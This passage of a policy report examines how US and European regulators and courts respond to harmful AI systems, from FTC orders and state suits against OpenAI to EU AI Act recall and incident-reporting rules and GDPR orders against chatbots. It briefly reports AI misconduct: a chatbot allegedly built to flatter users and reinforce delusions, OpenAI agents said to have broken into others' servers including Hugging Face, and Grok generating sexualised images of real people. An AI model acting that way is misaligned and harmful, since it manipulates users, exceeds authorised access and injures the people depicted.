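An FDA discussion paper of August 2026 on generative AI devices contains the most ambitious ideas. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists repeated benchmark tests, reviews by clinicians of a sample of outputs, and monitoring for declining performance. Any of these could catch a fault that individual reports miss. In return for such checks, the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale. Lenz doubts that it will, because it has been reluctant to do so in the past, and thinks that the monitoring may need new legal powers. The FDA's web page for the paper, *Considerations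 for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes it as a basis for discussion that proposes no change in policy.

### Notices in Europe and the gap for China

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must issue a field safety notice when they take corrective action, and national authorities publish these notices on their websites. Ren and colleagues used software to collect notices from 18 countries, including Switzerland and the UK, which are outside the EU. After removing duplicates and notices about accessories, they had 179 notices, covering 39 of the 903 devices.

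Companies had recalled 28 per cent of the devices that appeared only in the European notices, half of the 16 that also appeared in American adverse event reports, and 2.7 per cent of those in neither source. European notices might therefore help the FDA to spot problems, but a notice and an American recall may both announce the same repair. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching record in either source.

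The European and American totals do not show which system catches more faults. A field safety notice can concern anything from a labelling error to a malfunctioning algorithm. The sample also contains only devices that the FDA had authorised, so it omits those sold only in Europe.

These studies do not allow a comparison with China, where the National Medical Products Administration supervises devices. Ren and colleagues' sample includes 154 devices from Asian applicants, seven of which were recalled, but the recall data come from American records. Those records do not show whether a hospital in Shanghai using the same device received the same correction, or how long it waited.

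## What can US agencies and courts do when AI harms consumers?

NHTSA can order a recall of cars, and the FDA can order a recall of medical devices, even if the fault is in the software. No federal agency has a general power to recall AI software. When a chatbot, a hiring model or a shop's camera system harms people, the FTC, a state attorney general (the state's chief legal officer) or the injured people can bring a case. They have to show that a company broke a law, usually an older consumer protection law.

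### How the FTC obtains an order

The FTC's main statute forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to them. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits do not outweigh it. Neither test depends on how a product works, so both can apply to AI.

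Most cases end in a settlement. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, shows the usual process. FTC staff investigate and draft a complaint, and the company agrees to an order. The agency then publishes the documents for 30 days of public comment before deciding whether to make the order final. The FTC can also sue in federal court.

A final FTC order has the force of law. When the FTC announced the Everalbum settlement in January 2021, each violation of such an order could cost a company up to $43,280. But the agency usually can't fine a company for a first offence. In a letter about the Everalbum case, it urged Congress to allow such fines for privacy and data security violations.

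### What Rite Aid's cameras got wrong

From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or causing trouble. Employees uploaded pictures to a watchlist of tens of thousands of people, and the system alerted staff by phone when a customer seemed to match someone on the list. According to the FTC, the most common instruction was to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

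The FTC's complaint describes thousands of false matches. In one five-day period, the system reported the same person more than 900 times, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Another picture, which staff in the Bronx uploaded in May 2020, produced over 1,000 alerts in a few months, 99 per cent of them around Los Angeles. Employees followed customers, searched them and accused them in front of their families. CBS News reported that one employee searched an 11-year-old girl, who was so distraught that her mother missed work. False matches were more likely in stores in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group.

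Rite Aid could have seen that something was wrong without understanding the software, by counting the alerts per picture each week. But the FTC alleged that the company did not track how often matches were false. It also allegedly never tested the system's accuracy before using it, although its first supplier had expressly refused to vouch for that accuracy. The FTC further alleged that Rite Aid used blurry pictures after a supplier had warned that quality was essential, and that its training materials barely mentioned false matches.

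The settlement, which the FTC announced in December 2023, bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. Rite Aid had to delete the pictures and any models or algorithms developed from them. It also had 60 days to identify the companies that had received the pictures and tell them to delete their copies, according to HIPAA Journal. Before using any other automated biometric system for security, Rite Aid needs good evidence that the system is accurate. If it later has reason to believe that errors are putting consumers at risk, it must shut the system down, a term that works like a standing recall rule for a single company.

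The order came too late to stop the false accusations. Fierce Healthcare's *Rite Aid's 'reckless' use of AI facial recognition tech earns 5-year ban* reports that Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier. The terms the FTC announced include no compensation for shoppers and cover only algorithms developed from Rite Aid's pictures. A supplier that had trained its underlying model on other data could presumably keep selling that model to other shops.

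### Deleting a model as a penalty

The Rite Aid order's deletion requirement is an example of algorithmic disgorgement, an order to delete a model or algorithm built with unlawfully obtained or misused data. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, the remedy began with the FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. It is meant to stop a company from continuing to profit from a model it had no right to build.

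Everalbum's app grouped photos by the faces in them. The FTC alleged that the company told users this feature was off unless they turned it on, when for most of them it was on and they could not turn it off. Everalbum also used millions of faces from users' photos to develop facial recognition that it sold to businesses, and it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The second case concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app that WW (formerly Weight Watchers) marketed to children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that WW collected their data without proper parental consent.

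| | Everalbum (2021) | WW and Kurbo (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Data to delete | Photos and videos of users who had closed their accounts, within 30 days; numerical descriptions of faces made without consent, within 90 days | Data collected from children under 13, unless a parent later consented |
| Models to delete | Any developed even partly from users' biometric data, within 90 days | Any developed even partly from the children's data |
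| Proof of model deletion | Statement under penalty of perjury | Statement under penalty of perjury |
| Fine | None | $1.5 million, under children's privacy law |

The FTC relies heavily on the company's word that it has complied. Under the Everalbum order, the agency can demand further sworn reports within ten days, interview employees who agree to it, and pose as a customer. These powers may expose a careless lie, but the order does not require an outside engineer to search the company's servers for copies that should have been deleted. Everalbum, which renamed itself Paravision, filed a compliance report in 2022 that covers the deletions in one sentence referring to its earlier statements. The company was still selling facial recognition, which it said it had trained on public data sets, pictures of consenting employees and purchased images.

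Deletion may therefore be a lighter penalty than it sounds if the company can build a replacement from lawful data. In the Kurbo case, there may have been no model to delete. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that the FTC did not accuse the companies of training a model on the children's data or identify one for them to destroy.

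Removing a model from use is harder once it has left the company, because a trained model is a file and every copy works as well as the original. The Everalbum order binds the company, its staff, and anyone who knows of the order and is acting together with the company. It would probably not bind a stranger who had downloaded the model.

It is less clear whether an FTC order covers a model trained on another model's output. Suppose Everalbum had used its first model to label a million purchased photos, then trained a second model on those labels. The second model would never have processed a customer's photo, but it would have inherited much of what the first model learned from customers' photos. Lawyers could argue either way about whether Everalbum had developed the second model "in part" from customers' data. The Cambridge Analytica order seems to be broader, since it covers any algorithm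 that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data. Even then, the FTC would have to prove where the second model came from, and the company holds most of the evidence.

Ordering a company to delete a model can also be too harsh. One person's data can't easily be extracted from a trained model, so an order about a small part of the training data could destroy a product that millions of people use lawfully. Wilf-Townsend (2024) argues in *Ordering Model Deletion* that deletion would probably be disproportionate in cases such as the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, and proposes questions that courts should ask before ordering it.

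Deleting a faulty model also destroys the best evidence investigators have of what went wrong. The Everalbum order sensibly let the company keep material it had to preserve for a pending lawsuit or a government request.

### A narrower role for the FTC since 2025

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The first order the FTC set aside was a 2024 one that barred Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, from offering a service that could write false or misleading product reviews. The FTC did so on 22 December 2025 on the grounds that the facts in its own complaint did not amount to a violation and that the order did not benefit consumers, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI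 Company Rytr* (2025) reports that the FTC had only two members at the time, both Republicans.

The FTC now objects to condemning a tool merely because it "potentially could be used in a problematic manner", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). There is a good case for this position, because almost any writing tool can produce a fake review, and the person who posts it is the one deceiving shoppers.

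The decision also makes the FTC less useful for preventing harm. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, the agency is likely to require evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair, though the statute also covers practices that are only likely to cause injury. The FTC could probably still bring a case like Rite Aid's, which involved thousands of false matches, but it might not be able to act on a near miss.

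The FTC has continued to look into companion chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers. It used its power to gather information for studies, which does not require it to suspect any company of breaking the law. The companies must answer, but the FTC would have to bring a case to make them change a product.

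### Nine states sue over ChatGPT

States have done more than the FTC. Each has its own consumer protection law, and many of these laws allow fines for a first violation.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. In its ten-count complaint, the state also seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). Florida alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could hurt people and sold it as safe anyway. According to Legal Daily's *美佛罗里达州总检察长起诉OpenAI* (2026), the state argues that advertisements showed ChatGPT helping farmers and small businesses without disclosing that it can be wrong or make things up. It also argues that the chatbot tends to agree with users, which keeps them talking, supplies OpenAI with training data and can make people dangerously dependent. Florida cites a shooting at Florida State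 University in April 2025 that killed two people and injured six, and alleges that the suspect used ChatGPT to plan it. Florida prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in April 2026.

On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. The injunction would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without safeguards from a third party, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The state's concerns had by then grown well beyond chatbot conversations, and its request cites OpenAI systems that hacked into other organisations' servers (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*).

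Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others. The states want fines, damages and court orders that would make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless someone can show that they are aligned with human values. That would be an unusual question for a judge to decide under a consumer law, since researchers have no agreed test for alignment.

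OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system can be perfect. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. The company also said it would work with states on industry-wide policies, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which also reports dozens of private suits against OpenAI.

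The nine suits are at an early stage, and no court is known to have ruled on the allegations. California brought a different kind of case in November, over OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

### Lawsuits as a way of handling incidents

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that no regulator has asked for. In the ChatGPT cases, these could include internal test results, records of complaints and messages about whether to delay a release. Some states now require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents, but a court can examine ordinary consumer harms and events from years earlier. Much of this evidence may stay confidential, especially if the parties settle before trial.

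Courts can also award money to people who were hurt, which neither a software recall nor a Chinese rectification order does. Whether victims receive any depends on who sues, because fines go to the government. A bereaved family would usually need its own suit or a settlement that sets money aside for victims.

The delays are long compared with the other arrangements. Florida sued about 14 months after the university shooting and asked for an emergency order three months later. In Shanghai, officials summoned the operator of a companion app in the same month that the press reported harm to a child. A temporary injunction can shorten the delay, but the state has to persuade a judge before most of the evidence has been tested. A company may also change its product because it has been sued, or expects to be, which can protect users years before a verdict.

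Settlements often leave the cause of the harm undecided. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations, and it waived the requirement for findings of fact. The "findings" in its order establish only who the company is, that the FTC has jurisdiction and that the case is in the public interest. The complaint is much more informative, but it gives only the FTC's account. Another developer could learn more from a recall report like Waymo's.

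A state could win a verdict against OpenAI without showing why ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer. To prove deception, the state generally has to show that the company misled consumers about safety, and old test results or marketing plans could be enough. An engineer trying to prevent similar answers would need to know which version of the model gave the answer, what in its training made that answer likely, and whether the current version would still give it.

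## How does the EU AI Act remove a faulty system from the market?

The AI Act gives national authorities in the EU something close to a general power to recall AI software, which no US agency has. They can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system without first suing the company. The procedure is almost entirely untested. No recall under the Act is publicly known, and most of the rules it would be used to enforce start in December 2027 or later.

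The procedure applies mainly to high-risk systems. These are systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, marking exams or border control, and those that perform a safety function in products such as lifts.

### What the provider must do first

Under Article 72, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the provider must collect and analyse data on its system's performance for as long as the system is in use, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also look at how the system interacts with other AI systems.

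The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a mandatory template for providers' monitoring plans by February 2026. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template instead. A voluntary template lets providers fit the monitoring to their product, but an authority will find it harder to compare two hiring tools if each company measures different things. Providers may also lack the data they need most. For example, a company that sells hiring software may never learn how well its customers' new hires perform, and even the customers cannot observe how rejected candidates would have performed.

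Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and to tell its distributors and deployers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities. Providers will probably make most repairs at this stage, as makers of cars and medical devices do in the United States.

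### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 sets deadlines for reporting to the market surveillance authority in each country where a serious incident occurred.

| What happened | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, which broadly means a serious incident that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries | 2 days |
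| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The reporting deadlines are outer limits, counted from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the harm or, after a death, as soon as it suspects this. It can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later.

The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also tell the Commission about every serious incident, even if it takes no action. A provider that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

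China's deadlines for cybersecurity incidents are far shorter, but those rules probably do not cover discriminatory hiring software, as Article 73 does.

The provider must investigate without delay. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The Commission's draft guidance lists software updates and changes to log files as such alterations. A provider could probably stop the harm and still preserve the evidence by switching the system off and keeping a copy of the faulty version.

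### When a person makes the final decision

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on reporting serious incidents by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The final version had not appeared by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

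A serious incident can result "directly or indirectly" from an AI system. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, a malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it, even if a person made the final decision. In one of its examples, software misreads a scan, and a doctor relies on the incorrect reading and gives the wrong treatment. In another, a hiring tool rejects well-qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the remaining candidates.

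This broad reading makes sense because many high-risk systems advise people who make the final decision. If that decision broke the causal link between the system and the harm, the providers of these systems would rarely have to report incidents. However, the draft excludes harm from unexpected use or unexpected errors by users, so a provider may be tempted to blame the doctor.

The Commission's draft covers far fewer infringements of fundamental rights than the Act's wording does. It would require reports only of those that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale. That would spare authorities many minor reports. However, a provider that learns of one unfair rejection can't tell whether there are thousands more without investigating, and one that doesn't investigate may never find anything it has to report.

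### From evaluation to recall

An authority can investigate an AI system without waiting for the provider's report. Anyone who believes that a company has broken the Act can complain to the authority. Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act.

The provider of a high-risk system must give the authority full access to the system's documentation and training data. The authority can demand the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. If the authority cannot finish its evaluation because another company made the underlying general-purpose model, it can ask the AI Office for help, and the Office has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant.

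If the system breaks the rules, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if other product laws require it. The company must correct the system everywhere it has sold it in the EU. If the company does not, the authority must itself restrict, withdraw or recall the system in its own country.

The Act gives a company at most 15 days to obey but sets no deadline for the authority to finish its evaluation. NHTSA, by contrast, has time targets for its investigations, although it often misses them. In an urgent case, the seven-day rule may provide a deadline. Latham & Watkins notes that the measures an authority can take after an incident report include recalls and sales bans.

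A provider may have decided that its system is not high-risk and that most of these rules therefore do not apply. Article 80 lets the authority check that decision and, if it is wrong, order the provider to comply. If the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules, it also faces a fine.

Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. For example, software that ranks emergency calls might meet every accuracy requirement and still rank callers with a speech impediment too low. The authority can set a date by which the company must remove the risk, and the Commission then reviews the decision. This power could be valuable for AI because the people who write standards cannot foresee every way a system might fail.

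### When countries disagree

If a company ignores an order and the authority restricts or recalls the system, the authority must notify the Commission and the other EU countries. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in those countries must make sure appropriate restrictions apply in their own markets.

Under Article 81, the Commission must rule on an objection within six months of the original notification. If it supports the measure, every EU country must act against the system. Otherwise, the country that imposed the measure must lift it. For AI practices that the Act prohibits, the deadlines fall to 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision.

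This procedure stops one mistaken authority from closing the whole EU market to a product. But during a dispute, people in other member states may stay exposed to a dangerous system unless their own authority acts.

### One faulty hiring tool on the calendar

Suppose that in January 2028 an Italian company starts selling a tool that screens job applications, and employers in Italy and Ireland use it. The tool runs on another company's general-purpose model, so national authorities supervise it. In March, an Irish employer notices that the tool has rejected almost every woman who applied for an engineering job, and the Italian company finds the same pattern in Italy.

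The table assumes that the provider uses all the time it has and then refuses to obey. The six weeks for the evaluation are a guess.

| Date in 2028 | What happens | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | The Irish employer discovers the fault | None |
| 7 March | The employer tells the provider | 24 hours, under the draft guidance |
| 22 March | The provider reports to the Irish and Italian authorities | 15 days after it learns of the incident |
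| 29 March | The authorities take their first measures | 7 days after the report |
| 10 May | The Irish authority finishes its evaluation and orders a correction | None for the evaluation |
| 31 May | The provider's time to obey runs out | At most 15 working days |
| 1 June | The Irish authority recalls the tool in Ireland and notifies the other countries | "Without undue delay" |
| 1 September | If nobody has objected, other countries must act too | 3 months after notification |
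| 1 December | If Italy has objected, the Commission decides | 6 months after notification |

A cooperative provider could disable the tool on 7 March, the day it hears of the fault. If the provider resists, the Italian authority has the same incident report as Ireland and does not have to wait for Ireland to act. If the Italian authority did nothing, the provider could keep the tool running in Italy for almost nine months after the discovery.

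The deadline also depends on where the provider is based. If the company were based in Spain, the tool would have harmed people in two countries other than the provider's own, which would probably make the case a widespread infringement. The report would then be due on 9 March instead of 22 March, even though the harm to the women would be the same.

The EU's medical device laws would mostly govern a faulty clinical system. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of fundamental-rights infringements, because those laws already cover deaths and injuries. Their recall procedure also replaces the AI Act's wherever it gives equivalent protection.

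### Does anyone have to report yet?

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its main reasons for the delay are that technical standards and national authorities were late.

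The amendments postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 20. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, so the reporting duty in Article 73 formally applies already. It began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*.

Article 73 probably binds nobody in practice yet, because it applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk is among the postponed rules. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system reaches the market before the postponed rules start, its provider has to follow the Act only if the system's design changes significantly after they start. A company that sells a hiring tool today therefore appears to have no duty to report a serious incident under Article 73, though a court could read the law differently.

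This exemption could last for years. According to the European Parliament and Council, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling it afterwards, as long as the design does not change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but a private employer could use an exempt hiring tool indefinitely.

Many AI products change so often that they may soon lose the exemption for older systems. But the exemption creates a bad incentive for providers of the rest. A provider that finds a serious fault in an old system may prefer a small patch to a thorough redesign, because the redesign would bring the system under the full Act.

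Article 79 is more useful now because it covers any AI system that presents a risk, including systems that the Act bans. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the provider has taken adequate measures to prevent this. An authority could already order a company to withdraw such a system. The first recall under the Act may therefore involve a banned product rather than a faulty one.

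### The AI Office's new powers

The 2026 amendments also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of two groups of AI systems. The first group is systems built on a general-purpose model made by the same provider or by another company in its corporate group. The second is systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool that ran on its own model, it would report serious incidents to the AI Office rather than to national authorities. National authorities still supervise some systems in the first group, including those in regulated products, critical infrastructure and banking.

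Separate rules apply to the general-purpose models themselves. For AI systems, four new articles add to the ordinary powers of a market surveillance authority:

- Under Article 75a, the AI Office can demand information, enter a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff. It can also order the company to explain its system and to keep data that the Office needs as evidence.
- Under Article 75b, it can make a company's promises legally binding and close the case, then reopen it if the company breaks them.
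- Under Article 75c, it can order a company to comply and fine it. If the company still refuses, the Office can add penalties for each day of delay, up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or worldwide turnover.
- Under Article 75d, it must let companies see the evidence against them, with exceptions for confidential material. It must also publish its decisions, including the companies' names and any penalties.

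Some of these powers would have helped in cases outside the EU. The Office could have ordered a company like Everalbum to preserve its model for investigators before deleting it. Other developers could also learn more from a published decision that explains the technical cause than from the Chinese notices that mask product names.

Having one supervisor for the whole EU avoids disputes between countries, but it can add a delay at the start. If a national authority suspects one of these systems breaks the rules, it can ask the AI Office to act. The Office then has up to four months to either confirm that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. The amendments also allow the Office to start sooner, on its own initiative or after a complaint.

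The Office is still preparing to use these powers. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) comments on a draft of the detailed procedure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work.

### Objections to the procedure

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes broad industry criticism of the definition of a serious incident, because many of its terms are vague or undefined and companies cannot tell what they have to report. The draft guidance clarifies some of these terms. For example, it counts an injury as serious if it puts someone in hospital, and a disruption as irreversible if it destroys records that nobody can restore. Other parts are still unclear. To count, damage to property must make the property unusable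 for its purpose, but the draft adds that the damage should also exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price, which almost any such damage would. Several passages contain only an ellipsis in brackets where the Commission has yet to add text.

Companies may also have to report the same failure under several laws. EU rules on cybersecurity and essential services already require operators of power and water systems to report serious disruptions, with a first notice due within 24 hours. To limit this overlap, the European Commission's draft would require a report under the AI Act for AI systems in those sectors only if they infringe fundamental rights.

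This removes the duplication, but the Act's two-day deadline for critical infrastructure would then apply to very little. Another passage in the draft still treats a severe and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident under the AI Act. The final guidance needs to settle which reading is right.

The procedure also depends heavily on providers, who write their own monitoring plans, investigate their own failures and judge whether their systems probably caused the harm. A rejected job applicant usually can't see that the software treated hundreds of other people the same way. The Act provides some checks. Once the postponed rules apply, deployers must report serious incidents they identify. People can ask a deployer to explain the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and equality bodies can ask an authority to test the system. These checks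 work best when somebody already suspects a problem. Routine tests by the authorities would catch more faults that nobody has noticed.

Such tests require authorities with enough staff, and many EU countries missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to designate an authority. Almost a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum found that only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the Commission of their single points of contact, the authorities that coordinate with other countries under the Act. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had sent notifications that still depended on a final national decision. The postponement gives the others until December 2027, when the first high-risk rules apply. If a country misses that date too, providers could have no authority to report to there, and orders from other countries' authorities could go unenforced.

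## How have European authorities stopped AI systems under data protection and platform law?

European authorities have restricted several chatbots under two laws older than the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online platforms and places the strictest duties on the largest ones, such as X.

Under the GDPR, a national data protection authority can order a company to limit or stop its processing of people's data. A chatbot can't answer a question without processing what the user typed, so such an order can in effect stop the company from offering the service. Under the DSA, the European Commission supervises how the largest platforms handle risks. It can impose interim measures in urgent cases, accept binding commitments, or fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

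### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' payment cards, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of the bug from the press, and its president signed an urgent order against OpenAI on 30 March. The president could act alone, but the order would lapse unless the full four-member board confirmed it within a month, as Il Foglio (2023) explained.

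The order covered much more than the bug. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four main grounds: OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data, had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data, processed inaccurate data about people, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, and by 1 April its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced the withdrawal.

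OpenAI's managers met the Garante's board by video on 5 April. The board confirmed the order three days later, and on 11 April it set nine conditions, seven of them due by the end of the month (Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) gives the full list). OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met those seven. ChatGPT was available in Italy again that day, 29 days after the order, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023).

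| Problem in the order | What OpenAI reported on 28 April |
|---|---|
| People did not know about the data collection | A privacy policy covering training, with links on the home, login and sign-up pages |
| No legal basis for training | "Legitimate interest" as the legal basis, and forms for objecting to the use of one's data |
| False information about people | An email address and a form for requests, while OpenAI continued to research how to correct the data |
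| No age check | New users had to give a date of birth, and existing users had to declare that they were over 13 |

Three of these corrections are notices, forms and declarations, which a company can add to a website in weeks. The model generated the false information, and OpenAI did not yet have a way to correct it. The Garante had allowed for this by accepting deletion of a person's data where correction was technically impossible.

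The age check was also weak, because a child could type a false date of birth. In September 2023 OpenAI chose an outside company, Yoti, to verify ages through an app, an identity document or a selfie. Yoti's estimates from selfies were off by an average of 1.79 years, so the company could easily mistake a 12-year-old for a 13-year-old.

### The fine and the Rome court

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had not notified the Garante of the data breach, had trained its models without first establishing a legal basis, had given people too little information and had not verified users' ages. OpenAI had also failed to run the information campaign that the Garante ordered in 2023. The company had instead offered an interview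 with its chief technology officer and some notices in newspapers, without first agreeing the content with the Garante.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guaranteed the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the Garante's whole decision, holding that the Garante was the wrong authority to decide the case. It did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

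When a company has its main or only EU base in one country, that country's data protection authority normally leads on cross-border cases. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as such a base in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then, and it sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The court disagreed and relied on a 2019 opinion in which the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection authorities, wrote that such changes of authority "mainly" concern continuing violations. The court took "mainly" to mean that they can also concern violations that have ended.

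The case may now pass to Ireland, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm presumes in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). *Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal critique of the judgment, doubts that Ireland has power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had a recognised base there. If Ireland lacks that power, a company could launch a product unlawfully across Europe and then escape punishment by opening an office before any authority reached a decision.

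No other European authority has published a final GDPR decision on ChatGPT's launch period, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The only fine no longer stands, but OpenAI made its changes in response to the urgent order. The judgment leaves room for such orders because it treats Article 66 of the GDPR as an exception to the lead authority's role. That article lets a national authority take provisional measures for up to three months when people's rights need urgent protection.

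### Replika and DeepSeek

The Garante had used the same kind of order in February 2023 against Replika, a companion chatbot from the American company Luka. It was concerned about sexual replies to children and risks to emotionally fragile users, and it found no effective age check. That June it agreed to suspend the order if Luka met certain conditions. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million and found its age checks still flawed. It is unclear how completely Replika disappeared from Italy in the meantime.

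In January 2025 the Garante restricted the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek, which had gained millions of downloads within days (Garante Privacy, 2026). The companies had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores before the order.

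Cross-Border Data Forum says the ban was still in force in March 2026 and DeepSeek was effectively excluded from the Italian market. Some people in Italy may still have been able to use DeepSeek. Installed copies may have kept working, and people can reach a website unless its owner or their internet provider blocks it. Other companies can also run DeepSeek's models on their own servers, which an order against DeepSeek's own processing would not stop.

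OpenAI negotiated because it wanted its Italian users back. A company willing to ignore an authority has less reason to repair its product, so an order against it may reduce use in one country without making the system safer elsewhere.

### Grok's training data

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for the social network X. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train Grok, the xAI chatbot offered on X. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. Cross-Border Data Forum describes this as the first time a lead authority had used such powers over AI.

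The DPC got a similar result from Meta without going to court. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plans to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, easier ways to object and some filtering of outputs.

X's commitment covered the posts used to train Grok but not what Grok could do with photographs that users supplied, which caused much greater harm a year later.

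### Grok's sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could ask Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to figures from the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, cited in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok also produced at least 23,000 images that amounted to child sexual abuse material.

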